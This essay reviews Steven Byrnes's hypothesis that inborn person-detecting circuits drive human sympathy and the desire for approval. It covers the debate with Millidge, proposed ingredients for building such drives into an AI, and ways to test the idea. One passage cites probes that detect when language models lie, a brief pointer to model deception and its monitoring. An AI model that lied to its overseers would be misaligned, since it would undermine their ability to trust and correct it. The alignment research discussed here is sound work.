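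Millidge's best evidence against inborn compassion is slavery. Slave owners saw their slaves' faces and heard their voices every day, so their detectors must have been firing constantly, yet almost none of them objected. Millidge would rather be ruled by something with the morals of Claude Opus, a language model that learned them from text and further training, than by a randomly chosen human. He thinks the task is to get this highly verbal kind of morality into an AI's value function, though he agrees that studying the instincts would help.

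Byrnes answers that culture doesn't shape people's values by itself. People copy the habits and opinions of those they admire, and he traces that admiration to inborn drives. Moral movements also draw on feelings that people already have. Compassion and spite can both motivate a movement, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. As for slavery, he regards indifference as the default, which needs no special explanation, and compassion as the surprising response.

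That reply saves the hypothesis but lets it fit either outcome. When the detectors fire, the circuit explains any compassion that follows, and a lack of compassion is explained by saying that the owner saw the slave as unimportant or as an enemy. The hypothesis therefore needs independent evidence about which setting was active. Millidge's examples suggest that culture often determines the setting, even if he is wrong about where the feeling comes from.

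In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the experimental psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes a related argument about social rules. She rejects the view that people genetically inherit mental machinery specialised for handling norms, and argues that the evidence better supports a cultural account. The view she rejects differs slightly from Byrnes's hypothesis, which includes only a general reward for approval, not machinery for rules, and leaves it to each culture to determine what people approve of.

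Slepnev credited evolution, not a person's own learning, with attaching people to reality, but on Byrnes's hypothesis the person-detecting circuit depends on both. Evolution built the detectors and set when the predictors can learn, and a person learns about their sister over a lifetime of experience. This supports Slepnev's suggestion that designers should do part of the work of attaching an agent to reality from outside the agent, because its own rewards wouldn't teach it when to stop learning from them. The makers of a household robot also won't have the many generations that evolution had to discard settings that failed.

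### Three ingredients for an AI

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists what programmers would need to build something similar. The first is a set of concepts for human emotions, labelled so that the reward function can use them. The AI could have humanlike emotions itself and recognise the same patterns in other people, as the brain supposedly does. Or engineers could let it watch people until it formed such concepts, then find and label them in the network. Byrnes also considers building the concepts by hand, but suspects this makes little sense, because the hard part is how an emotion connects to everything else in the world.

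Byrnes leans towards finding and labelling. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to detect when models lie suggest that this kind of reading is possible, though recognising a lie is different from recognising grief. Any of the methods would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, but nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. The labels would also face the updating dilemma as the network went on learning.

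The second ingredient is that the AI must use these concepts whenever it notices or thinks about a person. The only plausible plan Byrnes can think of is to copy the brain's detectors and shifts of attention. Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech. He would also make it rewarding for the AI to pay attention to people. He would tune the detectors to people and not to animals, but he expects the AI to treat animals well if people want it to.

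Finally, these thoughts have to trigger Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Byrnes would have the AI watch many online videos, which could teach it sympathy but not a desire for approval, because the people in the videos aren't reacting to it. To learn that desire, it would need to talk with live humans who could say "great!" when it solved a problem. The programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counted.

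The videos are hard to reconcile with Anna's tablet, because an AI can learn sympathy from recordings only if recorded faces raise the flag, and the makers of Anna's robot wanted it not to respond to recorded faces. The robot would have to care about the person whose feelings were recorded without wanting to replay the video to produce more of those feelings. People seem able to care in this way, since a documentary about a famine can move someone to give money without making them want to watch it again. A designer would have to explain which part of the mechanism makes this possible.

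Face and speech detection is therefore the only part for which engineers could use existing technology. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes writes that nobody yet knows how to program Approval Reward into an AI, and in the discussion below the essay he says he has "strong concerns" that it wouldn't work on an AGI.

### Testing the hypothesis

Some animal evidence fits the hypothesis but also fits simpler ones. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes cites experiments in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would explain the behavior without his circuit. The isolated mice that sought company are also inconclusive evidence, because Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit.

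He doesn't know which cells carry the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, but he would look first in the hypothalamus. He suggests that the simplest approach would be to start from one of the inborn detectors, such as the one for faces, trace where its nerve fibres lead, and study each destination in turn. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help, and he expects one within years, not decades.

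Byrnes finds experiments on human volunteers less promising. A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed recording people's brow and cheek muscles while they thought about a rival, with prompts that switched quickly between the rival's admirable and blameworthy sides. If "friend" and "enemy" are opposite settings of one switch, smiles and frowns should alternate and never mix. Byrnes replied that he could explain either result, because a volunteer's mind may wander and nobody knows exactly how facial expressions relate to the circuits he proposes. His caution is reasonable, but it also makes it hard to find evidence against his theory from behaviour alone.

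Simulated agents would allow a more controlled test. Researchers could give two agents the same face detector and the same reward for a companion's apparent pleasure. One agent's person predictor would learn all the time, while the other's would learn only when the detector fired. If Byrnes is right about the pauses in learning, the first agent should gradually stop helping a companion who is out of sight, and the second should keep helping. The researchers could then play a video of the companion's smiling face on a screen in the room and measure how long the second agent takes to stop going to look for her.
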